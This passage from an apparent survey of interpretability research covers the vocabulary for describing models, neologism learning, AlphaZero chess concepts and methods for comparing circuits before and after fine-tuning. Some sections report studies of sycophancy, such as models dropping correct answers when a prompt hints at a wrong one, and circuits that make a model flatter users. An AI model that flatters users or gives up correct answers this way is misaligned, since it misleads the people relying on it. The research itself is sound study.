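Other features might need a long list as their label. The exceptions that feature absorption creates are arbitrary, as *DECODE* (2026) notes, so an accurate label for the "starts with L" feature would have to name "lion" and every other exception. A shorter label that left out the exceptions would be wrong for those tokens.

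Gurnee and colleagues found that the top words in the lens usually make sense, but at some positions and layers they don't. The researchers don't know whether the unclear readouts are noise, concepts that no single token names, or real content that people fail to recognise.

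## Why existing words fall short, and what has been proposed

Amodei's complaint that the field lacks the language to describe what training does covers at least three shortages, which people often run together:

- Psychological words, such as "belief" and "goal", have rules of use that people developed for one another, and nobody has settled how they apply to a language model.
- Researchers coined or borrowed technical words, such as "feature" and "circuit", for this very work, but they don't agree on the definitions.
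- A model may use concepts that no human has, so no language has a word for them.

Coining new words might help with alien concepts, but it would only add to the confusion over technical terms.

### Beliefs and goals

People say that someone believes something when what the person says, does and infers mostly fits together. In a language model, these can conflict. After the swap of "Spanish" for "French" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, the model called a Spanish passage French but continued it in Spanish. The model now believed the passage was in French if you judge beliefs by what a speaker reports, but not if you judge them by what a speaker does. Two people could agree on every measurement in the experiment and still disagree about what the model believed, because they use the word "believe" differently.

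"Goal" is also hard to apply to a model, because a person's goal normally survives a change of wording, while a model may pursue an aim under one prompt and drop it under a paraphrase. Researchers describing a single experiment can avoid such words and just report which outputs changed. But Patel wanted to know what training does to a model across all the situations it might meet, and a list of outputs isn't enough to answer that.

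The philosopher David Chalmers thinks the psychological vocabulary is worth keeping. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes describing AI systems by their propositional attitudes. These are attitudes towards propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside, wanting it to be hot, or assigning a probability to its being hot. People mostly explain one another this way, and Chalmers expects such explanations to be central for AI too. He challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system that records all of an AI's relevant attitudes over time.

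A thought log would answer Patel's question much more directly than a list of active features. If a feature for "fire" is active, the model might be representing that the building is on fire, that it isn't, or that a character in a story fears it might be. The feature alone doesn't distinguish these cases, which could lead to very different behaviour.

But to build the log, researchers would need to know what makes a representation a belief rather than, say, a supposition. They could require that it affect the model's answers, inferences and actions consistently. The "French" representation would then meet this requirement in some tasks but not in others, and the log would need an entry for something that is only partly a belief. Chalmers's proposal gives researchers a good reason to work out rules for applying these words, but it doesn't provide any.

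### Technical words with several meanings

Definitions of "feature" and "circuit" differ from one paper to the next, and even the name of the field is ambiguous. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four uses of "mechanistic interpretability". The narrow technical sense is finding causal mechanisms inside a network, and the broad technical sense is any description of a model's internals. Some people use the term for the work of a particular research community, many of whose members came to the subject through AI safety, and others use it for all interpretability research.

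Using a probe to predict a sentence's sentiment from a model's activations counts as mechanistic interpretability in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one, because the probe doesn't show that the model uses that information. Whether it counts in the community sense depends on who trained the probe.

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the ambiguity is partly a historical accident. Olah coined the term while working on image classifiers, to distinguish the study of circuits from most interpretability research at the time, which highlighted the pixels that mattered to a classification. Language researchers had been examining neurons, attention and probes since about 2016, so the contrast no longer made much sense when Olah's community turned to language models.

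Some researchers have tried to make the definition stricter. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version, which requires a valid explanation to concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a continuous causal chain and make testable predictions. A stricter proposal requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude most early work in the field, including the discovery of induction heads, which describes only part of the path.

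Vague terms don't always hold a science back; biologists have learned a great deal about species while still arguing about what a species is. They become a problem when a sentence could mean two different things. Suppose someone reports that training weakened GPT-2's circuit for choosing names. If a circuit is any small set of parts that *can* do the task, the report might be about the three-edge circuit that usually picks the right name in isolation. Training could destroy that circuit without affecting how the model normally chooses a name. Researchers can avoid this confusion without a new word by stating which existing meaning they intend.

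### The argument for new words

The best-known argument that people lack words for a model's concepts comes from three researchers at Google DeepMind. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, treat interpretability as a problem of communication. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Humans and machines have different concepts.
2. To understand and control machines, people must be able to refer to machine concepts and convey human ones.
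3. Existing words don't let people do this precisely and concisely.
4. So people should develop neologisms, meaning new words for these concepts.

They assume the first premise and illustrate it with a game of Go that the program AlphaGo won against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They suspect that the game's 37th move, which surprised expert players, came from a general concept that people still don't know. They also expect differences even where a model seems to share a human concept, such as sentiment.

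The "Olympic athletes" feature that missed a skier when the sentence was in Serbian Cyrillic may only show that the model has an incomplete version of our concept, not that it has an alien one. Someone who reads Cyrillic badly would miss the skier too, and we wouldn't say they had a different concept of an athlete. An alien concept should differ from ours in some systematic way that helps the model do something.

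Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap, because people by definition don't yet know how to do what such systems can do. They are answering the objection that the gap will close by itself as models grow, since larger models already share more of our concepts than smaller ones did. Their argument is a good one for a program that teaches itself a game, but for models that learn mostly from human writing, it's harder to say how much of their ability depends on concepts missing from that writing.

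The second premise is plausible, but it requires very little. "Feature 4,217 in layer 20" refers to something in a model, and so did Amodei's "this circuit within here". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it. They add that a useful new word should name something just outside what people already understand, so that people can learn it with help.

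On the third premise, they concede more than their title suggests. They agree that any concept may be describable in ordinary language if the description is long enough, but they object that long descriptions are clumsy and hard to combine. With the word "house" we can make "houseboat" and "courthouse", which would be difficult if we had to describe a house each time. So the argument shows at most that new words would be very convenient, not that people can't understand AI without them.

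Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also give a reason for new words that doesn't require alien concepts. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", whose activity matched the sentiment of a text reasonably well. They would call its concept $\textit{sentiment}_M$, with the $M$ for "machine" as a reminder that it probably differs from ours in ways nobody has yet studied. I think this is their most useful point for safety work, because an auditor who sees the label "deception" will naturally assume that it covers everything people call deception. A plain number would serve as the same warning, but it would be much harder to use in a sentence.

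### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to look for alien concepts, because a program that learns only by playing itself can't have copied its concepts from people. AlphaZero learned chess this way, and Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched it for alien concepts and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the line it chose with lines it had explored and rejected. They looked for directions in its activations, with few non-zero entries, that were stronger at each step of the chosen line than at the steps of the rejected ones. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the comparison. They treated each direction they found as a candidate concept.

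They then filtered the candidates. To find out whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. To find out whether a concept was new, they collected AlphaZero's activations on positions from human games and from its own games. They then measured how well each set could reconstruct the concept's direction $v$:

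$$\text{novelty}(v) = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

The vectors $u_i^h$ are the main directions in the activations from human games, and the $u_i^a$ are those from AlphaZero's games. A positive score means AlphaZero's games reconstruct the concept better. The researchers kept only concepts with a positive score for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1%. This filter tests whether a pattern is unusual in human play, but people might still be able to describe the patterns that pass.

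Four grandmasters then each tried puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new ones. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. Together, they solved about 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the continuations and 24 of 52 after.

This is encouraging, but it's weak evidence that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. The new puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have just got used to AlphaZero's style, since a solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers didn't include a comparison group of people who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, although they made this comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero.

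In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its best square. AlphaZero first moved it to another square, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, which made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, but solved two of the four new ones after studying AlphaZero's lines.

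After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster easily explained it in ordinary chess terms. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from human players mainly in how it connects concepts with positions, because rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, make people overlook other plans. If so, the new knowledge may be largely about when to use familiar ideas. That is still a difference between human and machine, but a smaller one than the first premise suggests.

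The study also shows that people can learn from a machine without a new word. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that communicating such concepts may need new language, and say they got around this by relying on the champions' ability to generalise from examples. A name would still help a grandmaster pass the idea on, as "fork" and "pin" help any chess teacher. Teaching by example works only if the pupil is nearly able to find the answer already. Chess champions meet this condition, but nobody has comparable expertise in whatever concepts a language model uses to decide how to answer.

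### Training a word into a model

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also proposed a way to teach a new word to a language model. The model stores an input vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. They add a token $w$ and train only its embedding $E_w$:

$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt that contains the new word, $y_c$ is an answer that fits the intended meaning, and $y_r$ is one that doesn't. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model favours $y_c$ over $y_r$. All other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

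In their first experiment, they trained a new word to replace "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". An ordinary Gemma model never met the length limits in their test, but many of its answers did when the new word replaced "ensure".

Another new word meant "give me a varied answer". To test it, they asked the model to guess a number from 1 to 9, again and again. Someone guessing at random would find the right number within 10 guesses 69% of the time, since

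$$1 - \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{10} \approx 0.69$$

Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it found the number only about 20% of the time. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

Both of these words convey a human concept to the model. The researchers also tried to learn a concept from the model, by training a word on answers that Gemma had rated highly. Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for "extremely" good ones in this new sense, and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good ones. When asked for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. This shows that Gemma tends to give refusals low ratings, but plain English can already express that, and the researchers could have found it by reading the ratings.

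Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on a version of Gemma with 4 billion parameters. They trained words for seven simple concepts, including flattery and wrong answers, and measured how much of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples each word closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the word} - \text{normal score}}{\text{score of the training examples} - \text{normal score}}$$

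They also asked the model what each new word meant. Another model condensed its answers into an English description, which the researchers put in the prompt in place of the word. They also replaced the word with single-word synonyms that the model suggested.

| Concept | New word | English description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
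| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

A single trained vector can evidently control a behaviour well, and the model can often describe what the vector does without being trained on any description of it. Single existing words did much worse, which supports the view that new words can be more precise. But the English descriptions did nearly as well as the new words on average, so for these concepts at least, a long enough description in ordinary language was adequate.

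A description can also have the right effect without being accurate. The one for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters, which produces wrong answers but isn't what "wrong" means. Gemma also gave "lack" as a synonym for a word the researchers had trained it to read as "in a single sentence". When they asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 43 sentences to 16, and those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from a median of 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because it means brevity to both models but not to people. This is a small piece of evidence for the first premise.

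The main weakness of these experiments as evidence that new words are needed is that the researchers nearly always began with a concept they could already name. For example, they produced the flattering answers by asking another model, in English, to flatter the user. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared two new words directly with the English instructions used to generate their training answers. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the instruction did better, closing 85.7% against the word's 69.2%.

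Evidence is also mixed on whether new words combine well, as "house" does in "houseboat". When Park and colleagues used both of their words in one prompt, the answers were still fairly short, but the word for child-friendliness closed only 23% of its gap. Hewitt and colleagues had more success by training three words together, for answers that were short, full of numbers, or more probable according to Gemini. On requests for all three at once, the new words scored 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.39 for prompts with five worked examples. Most of the advantage came from the word for "more probable", which succeeded 67% of the time when used alone, compared with 28% for the examples. People have no everyday word for that concept and can't easily recognise it in a text, so this is probably the best case so far for training a new word. For short answers alone, the examples did better.

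None of this locates anything inside the model, because a trained word is an input that causes a behaviour through whatever circuits the model already has. Africa and Holmes (2026) put such a word to a more practical use in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. They attached an unwanted trait to the word during fine-tuning and then deleted the word, which worked for some traits but not for sycophancy or harassment.

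### Rival explanations of the same networks

Researchers can also disagree about a mechanism when they have all the words they need. The network that learned clock arithmetic belongs to a larger family, trained on what mathematicians call groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every step can be undone. Another example is the 120 ways to rearrange five cards, combined by doing one rearrangement after another. Small networks can learn to predict the result of combining two elements, and researchers have explained how they do it in different ways.

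In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda explained such networks by means of representations. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element $a$, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. On this account, the network works out $\rho(a)\rho(b)$, which equals $\rho(ab)$, and then scores each possible answer $c$:

$$\text{score}(c) = \text{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right)$$

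The trace, written $\text{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If $c$ is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which gives the highest possible score.

In 2024, Stander and colleagues explained networks trained on rearrangements of five and six cards in terms of cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of a group. For instance, the 24 rearrangements of five cards that move the first card to third place form a coset. If $b$ moves the first card to third place, and $a$ moves the card in third place to fifth, then doing $b$ and then $a$ moves the first card to fifth. Enough facts of this kind determine the combined rearrangement, so no matrices need to be multiplied.

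Much of the evidence can fit both accounts because the mathematics overlaps. A function that records where each rearrangement sends the first card is also a combination of a constant and the entries of one particular representation. So finding that a neuron's activity is such a combination doesn't show whether the network is multiplying matrices or keeping track of cards.

In a 2025 paper, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues described further structure in these networks and partly unified the two accounts. They also used their explanation to prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy, which is a demanding test because a vague or mistaken explanation won't support a short proof. They couldn't get useful guarantees from the earlier explanations alone.

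"Representation" and "coset" are both old terms with exact definitions, so the dispute did not come from a shortage of words. It arose even though the networks had only one hidden layer and the researchers knew exactly what task each network had learned. Language models have many layers, and researchers don't know exactly what tasks they have learned, so several descriptions may fit the same experiments equally well.

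### What might be missing instead of words

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the field lacks a general procedure for getting from experimental results to claims about mechanisms. They draw on neuroscience, which faced the same difficulty earlier, and propose that researchers separate several questions: whether the neuron, feature or circuit under study is the right thing to study; whether the system uses the information found there; what the part does and how the parts depend on one another; and which of these findings hold across training runs and models. Each answer also depends on how researchers measure.

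The most relevant distinction here is between showing that a part matters and showing what it does. Hu and colleagues credit Sharkey and colleagues with pointing this out too. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but permanently destroying it causes only temporary problems. Sudden silencing also disrupts other regions that receive signals from the silenced one, so it doesn't show what the silenced region itself contributes.

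Researchers can compare several interventions to find out how parts depend on one another. For example, before a mouse makes a planned movement, activity in each half of its brain predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover in time. Evidently each half can keep the plan and restore it in the other, which researchers could not have learned by silencing one half alone.

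Hu and colleagues report no language-model experiments of their own, and other researchers already use most of these distinctions separately. But their scheme is useful for checking whether the evidence supports a term. For example, steering with the refusal direction shows that the direction affects refusal, but a different experiment would be needed to justify calling it a "harm detector".

Others think that the field needs better units, or a theory, before it can choose good words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that a complete map of a model's features and circuits would not be enough, because biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand it. This is a fair point, but it also counts against new words, because each of the worm's 302 neurons has a name. Similarly, Joseph Priestley isolated oxygen in 1774 and named it "dephlogisticated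 air", after a mistaken theory of burning. He could refer to the gas, but it took Lavoisier's theory to explain what it was.

Naming features too early could cause the same trouble. If researchers named each feature in one sparse autoencoder, many of those names would refer to nothing in an autoencoder trained with a different seed. Hu and colleagues suggest looking for what stays the same across such changes, and that would also be the better thing to name.

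Finally, safety work may not need full descriptions. Barez and colleagues distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at complete understanding, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which focuses on interventions that help with safety-related tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has adopted the pragmatic approach. If a measurement predicts when a model will flatter users, and an intervention stops the flattery, developers can use both without knowing what the circuit computes, just as doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

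This is reasonable as long as developers can test the cases they care about. But someone who called the second-guessing neurons in Qwen3.5-2B "sycophancy neurons" would have little reason to suspect that removing them also stops the model from correcting users' mistakes. A good description helps people decide which other tests to run, and is most useful in situations nobody has thought to test.

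## Comparing the circuit before and after training

To say that training weakened a circuit, researchers have to examine two models, the original and the trained one. Suppose they have found a circuit that made the original model flatter its users. Training could have affected it in several ways:

- weakened it, so that the same components do the same job with less effect;
- removed it, so that those components no longer do the job whatever input they get;
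- moved its function, so that other components now produce the flattery;
- left it intact but idle, because the usual prompts no longer activate it;
- left it intact and active, while later layers cancel its output.

Researchers can tell these apart with three interventions on the trained model. They can ablate the original circuit. They can give the circuit the inputs it received in the original model on the same prompt, and let the trained weights compute the output. Or they can replace the circuit's output with the one it produced in the original model on that prompt.

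| What training did | Ablate the circuit | Restore its old inputs | Insert its old output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened it | Flattery falls, but by less than in the original model | Flattery stays weak | Flattery returns |
| Removed it | No change | No change | Flattery returns if later layers still respond |
| Moved its function | Flattery mostly continues | Little change | Flattery may increase |
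| Left it idle | No change | Flattery returns | Flattery returns |
| Cancelled it later on | No change, or the score falls further | No change | No change |

Ablation alone gives the same result for a circuit that is gone and one that is idle. If later layers are cancelling the circuit, researchers have to ablate the cancelling parts to bring the flattery back. The table lists each change separately, but real training may make several at once, and backup components can hide any of them.

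Inserting activations from another model can also mislead, because the rest of the network may not use them in the same way. When a change seems to lie in the late layers, *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) recommends checking for this problem by testing those layers twice, once after the trained model's early layers and once after the original's. If the late change works only after the trained model's early layers, it isn't a complete account of what training did.

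### A circuit that survived fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind, introduced patching between models. Its prompts listed the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ended with a phrase such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B named the right object 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned to do arithmetic scored 82%, though the fine-tuning data had nothing to do with boxes.

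The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in the original model. Some of the heads work out the position of the right object in the list and pass it to the end of the prompt, where others use the position to fetch the object. The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions, replacing the output of every other head with its average:

| Model | Training data | Full model | The 72 heads alone | Share kept |
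|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None added | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% | 88% |

In the arithmetic models, the old circuit alone did better than the whole original Llama. Random circuits of the same size scored about zero. When Prakash and colleagues inserted the outputs of an arithmetic model's object-fetching heads into Llama, Llama's accuracy rose to that of the arithmetic model, so the two models' activations were evidently still compatible.

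However, a new search of each arithmetic model found 175 heads, including most of the original circuit. Measuring only the original 72 heads would have correctly shown that they survived and improved, but would have missed about a hundred others. The study covers one task and leaves all the MLPs running. It also looked only at training that made a model better at something, so it can't show what happens to a circuit when developers train against its behaviour.

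### Circuit Distance

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, proposed a way to measure how much a circuit changes. (They are not the group that found many circuits for the name task in GPT-2.) For each connection from component $i$ to component $j$, they patch the connection and record how much the model's logits $L$ change, ignoring the sign. They then add up the differences between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the trained weights $\theta_1$:

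$$I_\theta(i \to j) = \left|L_\theta(x \mid \text{patch } i \to j) - L_\theta(x)\right|$$

$$\text{CD} = \sum_{(i,j)}\left|I_{\theta_0}(i \to j) - I_{\theta_1}(i \to j)\right|$$

CD stands for Circuit Distance. They also rescale it so that they can compare tasks whose logits differ in size.

Here is an invented example with three connections:

| Connection | Effect before | Effect after | Difference |
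|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Total | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.20 |

Before training, a search would pick out A and B and probably discard C. Training reduces the combined effect of A and B by 81%, from 0.80 to 0.15, but raises C's effect from 0.05 to 0.60, so the total effect falls by only 12%, from 0.85 to 0.75. A researcher who measured only A and B would wrongly report that training had nearly eliminated the circuit. These figures assume that the effects of the three connections add up, which they wouldn't if one were a backup for another.

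Researchers therefore have to repeat the search on the trained model, and they need to search each model several times because the results vary. Predicting the new circuit might save some work. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) describes a method for predicting it from the weights before fine-tuning. On four tasks in Mistral-7B, the predicted circuits matched the final ones better than those from the methods it was compared with. But researchers can check such a prediction only by searching the trained model.

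A large Circuit Distance doesn't necessarily mean that a circuit has moved. If training had reduced all three connections to zero, the distance would be 0.85. If it had doubled A and B and left C alone, the distance would be 0.80, even though nothing had moved. The formula also ignores signs, so a connection that used to raise the score for flattery by 0.5 and now lowers it by 0.5 adds nothing to the distance. The signed effects of the main connections are therefore worth reporting along with the sum.

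### Circuit Stability

The same researchers measure how consistent a circuit is across examples. They draw two random subsets $s$ and $s'$, each with 20% of the task's data, find a circuit $C$ with each, and rank all the connections by effect:

$$\text{CS}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\left[\rho\left(C_s^\theta,\ C_{s'}^\theta\right)\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders. Chen and colleagues read a large distance with high stability as a sign that the mechanism has moved to a new, settled set of components. A large distance with low stability suggests that the mechanism is still reorganising. Low stability is also a reason to distrust the distance, since a different sample of prompts might have given a different value.

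Researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on five tasks, including arithmetic and choosing the right pronoun, while also training the models to keep answering science questions as before. They measured the circuits at 20 points in each of ten passes through the data. Circuits changed substantially in every task, and the attention components generally changed more than the MLP components. In further tests on Mistral-7B, the change, measured as a distance, was 1.65 × 10⁻⁵ for attention and 0.84 × 10⁻⁵ for MLPs on continuing a repeated sequence, and 1.20 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.41 × 10⁻⁵ on recalling facts. On the pronoun task, MLPs changed slightly more than attention, at 0.95 × 10⁻⁵ compared with 0.89 × 10⁻⁵.

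It's not clear how to interpret the difference between attention and MLPs. Chen and colleagues treat each weight matrix as a component, so Mistral-7B has thousands of attention components but only 64 MLP components. If they added up the changes, as in their formula, a typical MLP component must have changed more than a typical attention component. Their conclusion makes sense if they averaged over connections. The values are so small that they probably did, but the formula doesn't include averaging.

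In one test that used only questions Mistral-7B already answered correctly, training still changed the circuits for three tasks about as much as before, and accuracy fell by 3 to 7 percentage points. On the name task, increasing the number of training examples from 500 to 100,000 reduced the attention distance only from 1.57 to 1.50, though attention stability rose from 0.55 to 0.70.

These results seem to contradict Prakash and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning mostly keeps the existing circuit, but both can be right about the same model if training strengthens the old components and brings new ones into the circuit. Prakash and colleagues tested whether the old components could still perform most of the task, whereas these results come from adding up every change in every connection.

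The size of the circuit isn't a reliable guide to what happened either. The box-tracking circuit more than doubled in size after arithmetic training, but Senthil Kumar found that ordinary fine-tuning on short-answer tasks roughly halved the size of the circuits that a repeated search returned. A circuit can also become less important. Li and Subramani followed the name task through the training of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. The circuit's necessity, measured by ablating it, was 50 to 70% for most of that training, but fell to between 9 and 13% after a final phase on specially selected text. Other components may have started doing part of the task.

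### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

The method of training may affect how much of a circuit survives. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. They looked for the attention heads that mattered for chemistry questions in the original model and in each trained version. At peak performance on the new task, the reinforcement learning model kept 15.8 percentage points more of the original circuit than the supervised model.

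In the training runs that reached high scores, the share of original heads that remained was:

| Stage | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| After one pass through the data | 63.5% | 69.8% |
| After two passes | 59.0% | 72.5% |

The original circuit contained 297 heads, 51.6% of all the heads in the model, so any two circuits of this size would overlap a lot by chance. In the overall comparison, the supervised model's circuit had about 265 heads and kept 52% of the original ones. A random set of that size would contain 46% of them. The reinforcement learning model's circuit had about 296 heads and kept 68%, compared with 51% expected by chance. By this calculation, the supervised model's circuit overlapped with the original only slightly more than a random one would, and the difference in size accounts for about 5 points of the 16-point gap between the two trained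 models' circuits.

The researchers started reinforcement learning from the supervised model, not the original. If the figures are right, the extra training brought the circuit closer to its original state. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning can restore damaged parts, but the search may also have returned more of the same heads by chance.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues connect the difference to earlier findings that reinforcement learning makes models forget less. The connection is plausible but indirect, because their circuit is for chemistry questions, which are close to what they were training the model to do. To explain why a model forgets how to write code, for instance, one would want to compare its circuits for writing code before and after training. They also tested only one model, which has 3 billion parameters, and left out the MLPs.

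### The same heads with a different trigger

Training can change when a circuit is active without changing the circuit much. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies models that abandon a correct multiple-choice answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B". In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, resetting the outputs of eight attention heads to their values without the hint reversed 69 to 92% of the switched answers. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

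To test whether alignment training had built this behaviour into the heads, researchers copied some of the heads' weights from the original model into the aligned one. The aligned model still gave in to hints about as often as before. The copied weights therefore don't account for the difference between the models, although the heads still received inputs from layers that training had changed.

Fine-tuning the original Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations, none of which contained a hint, was enough to activate the heads in a chat. In chat format, the fine-tuned model followed hints at least as often as a version that other developers had trained on 939,000 examples.

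The same study shows how prompt format can distort a comparison. In chat format, four of the six models seemed to give in more often after alignment training. But most of the original models could barely answer questions in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. When Gupta and colleagues tested both versions in plain text, which both could handle, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four.

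They also compared two successive stages of post-training, the last of which was reinforcement learning. In two models, they ran the checkpoint from each stage with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, changing nothing else. This moved the effect of a suggested answer 61 to 73% of the way to the other stage's level. In one model, some random sets of layers did as well, but those sets included a layer with an important head from the circuit. When the researchers excluded such layers, random sets moved the effect less than 30% of the way.

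Training can also change how a model encodes information, which can make measurements along a fixed direction misleading. Suppose training turns the activation for some property by 60 degrees without changing its length. Its projection on the old direction halves, since $\cos 60^\circ = 0.5$, so the property seems to have weakened even though the model represents it as strongly as before. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar effect in which probes trained on one version of a model became less accurate on the other version at the position where the answer begins, especially in deeper layers. Probes trained separately on each version could still read the information. Researchers should therefore find the direction again in the trained model before concluding that training weakened the property.

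### Crosscoders

All of these comparisons start from a chosen behaviour. Model diffing can also start by searching for what training changed, then investigate what those changes do. Separate sparse autoencoders for the two models would differ because of their random seeds as well as the language model's training. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning a single set of features for both models.

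Anthropic's researchers introduced this use of crosscoders in 2024. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe how they work. The crosscoder takes the activations of the original ("base") model and the trained ("chat") model on the same text, and computes one list of feature activations $f_j$, mostly zeros. Each feature has two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations:

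$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\ \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

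A feature counts as new in the chat model if its score is at least 0.9, lost if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

The original crosscoders made many shared features look new. Their training objective included a penalty on each feature, equal to its activation times the combined length of its two directions:

$$f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

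This penalty can shrink a short direction to zero. Suppose a feature has activation 1 and its true lengths are 1.0 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model. If the crosscoder minimises the squared error plus 0.4 times the length, the best lengths are 0.8 and 0. The feature then scores 1 and looks entirely new, even though it was already in the base model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

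The penalty can also lead the crosscoder to split one shared feature in two, a problem called latent decoupling. A shared feature with activation 1 and a direction of length 1 for each model incurs a penalty of 2. If the crosscoder instead uses one feature for the base model and another for the chat model, the penalty is $1 + 1$, which is also 2. The penalty therefore doesn't favour the correct description, and researchers who saw the split features would think that training had deleted one feature and created another.

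To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly new feature and ask how much of its chat direction would best help to rebuild the *base* model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\lVert \beta\,f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\rVert^2$$

They compute the same number for the chat model and divide the base model's number by it. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. To find out which error occurred, they repeat the calculation on the part of the base activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part that it missed. A decoupled feature appears in the rebuilt part, because other features represent it there, and a shrunken feature appears in the missed part.

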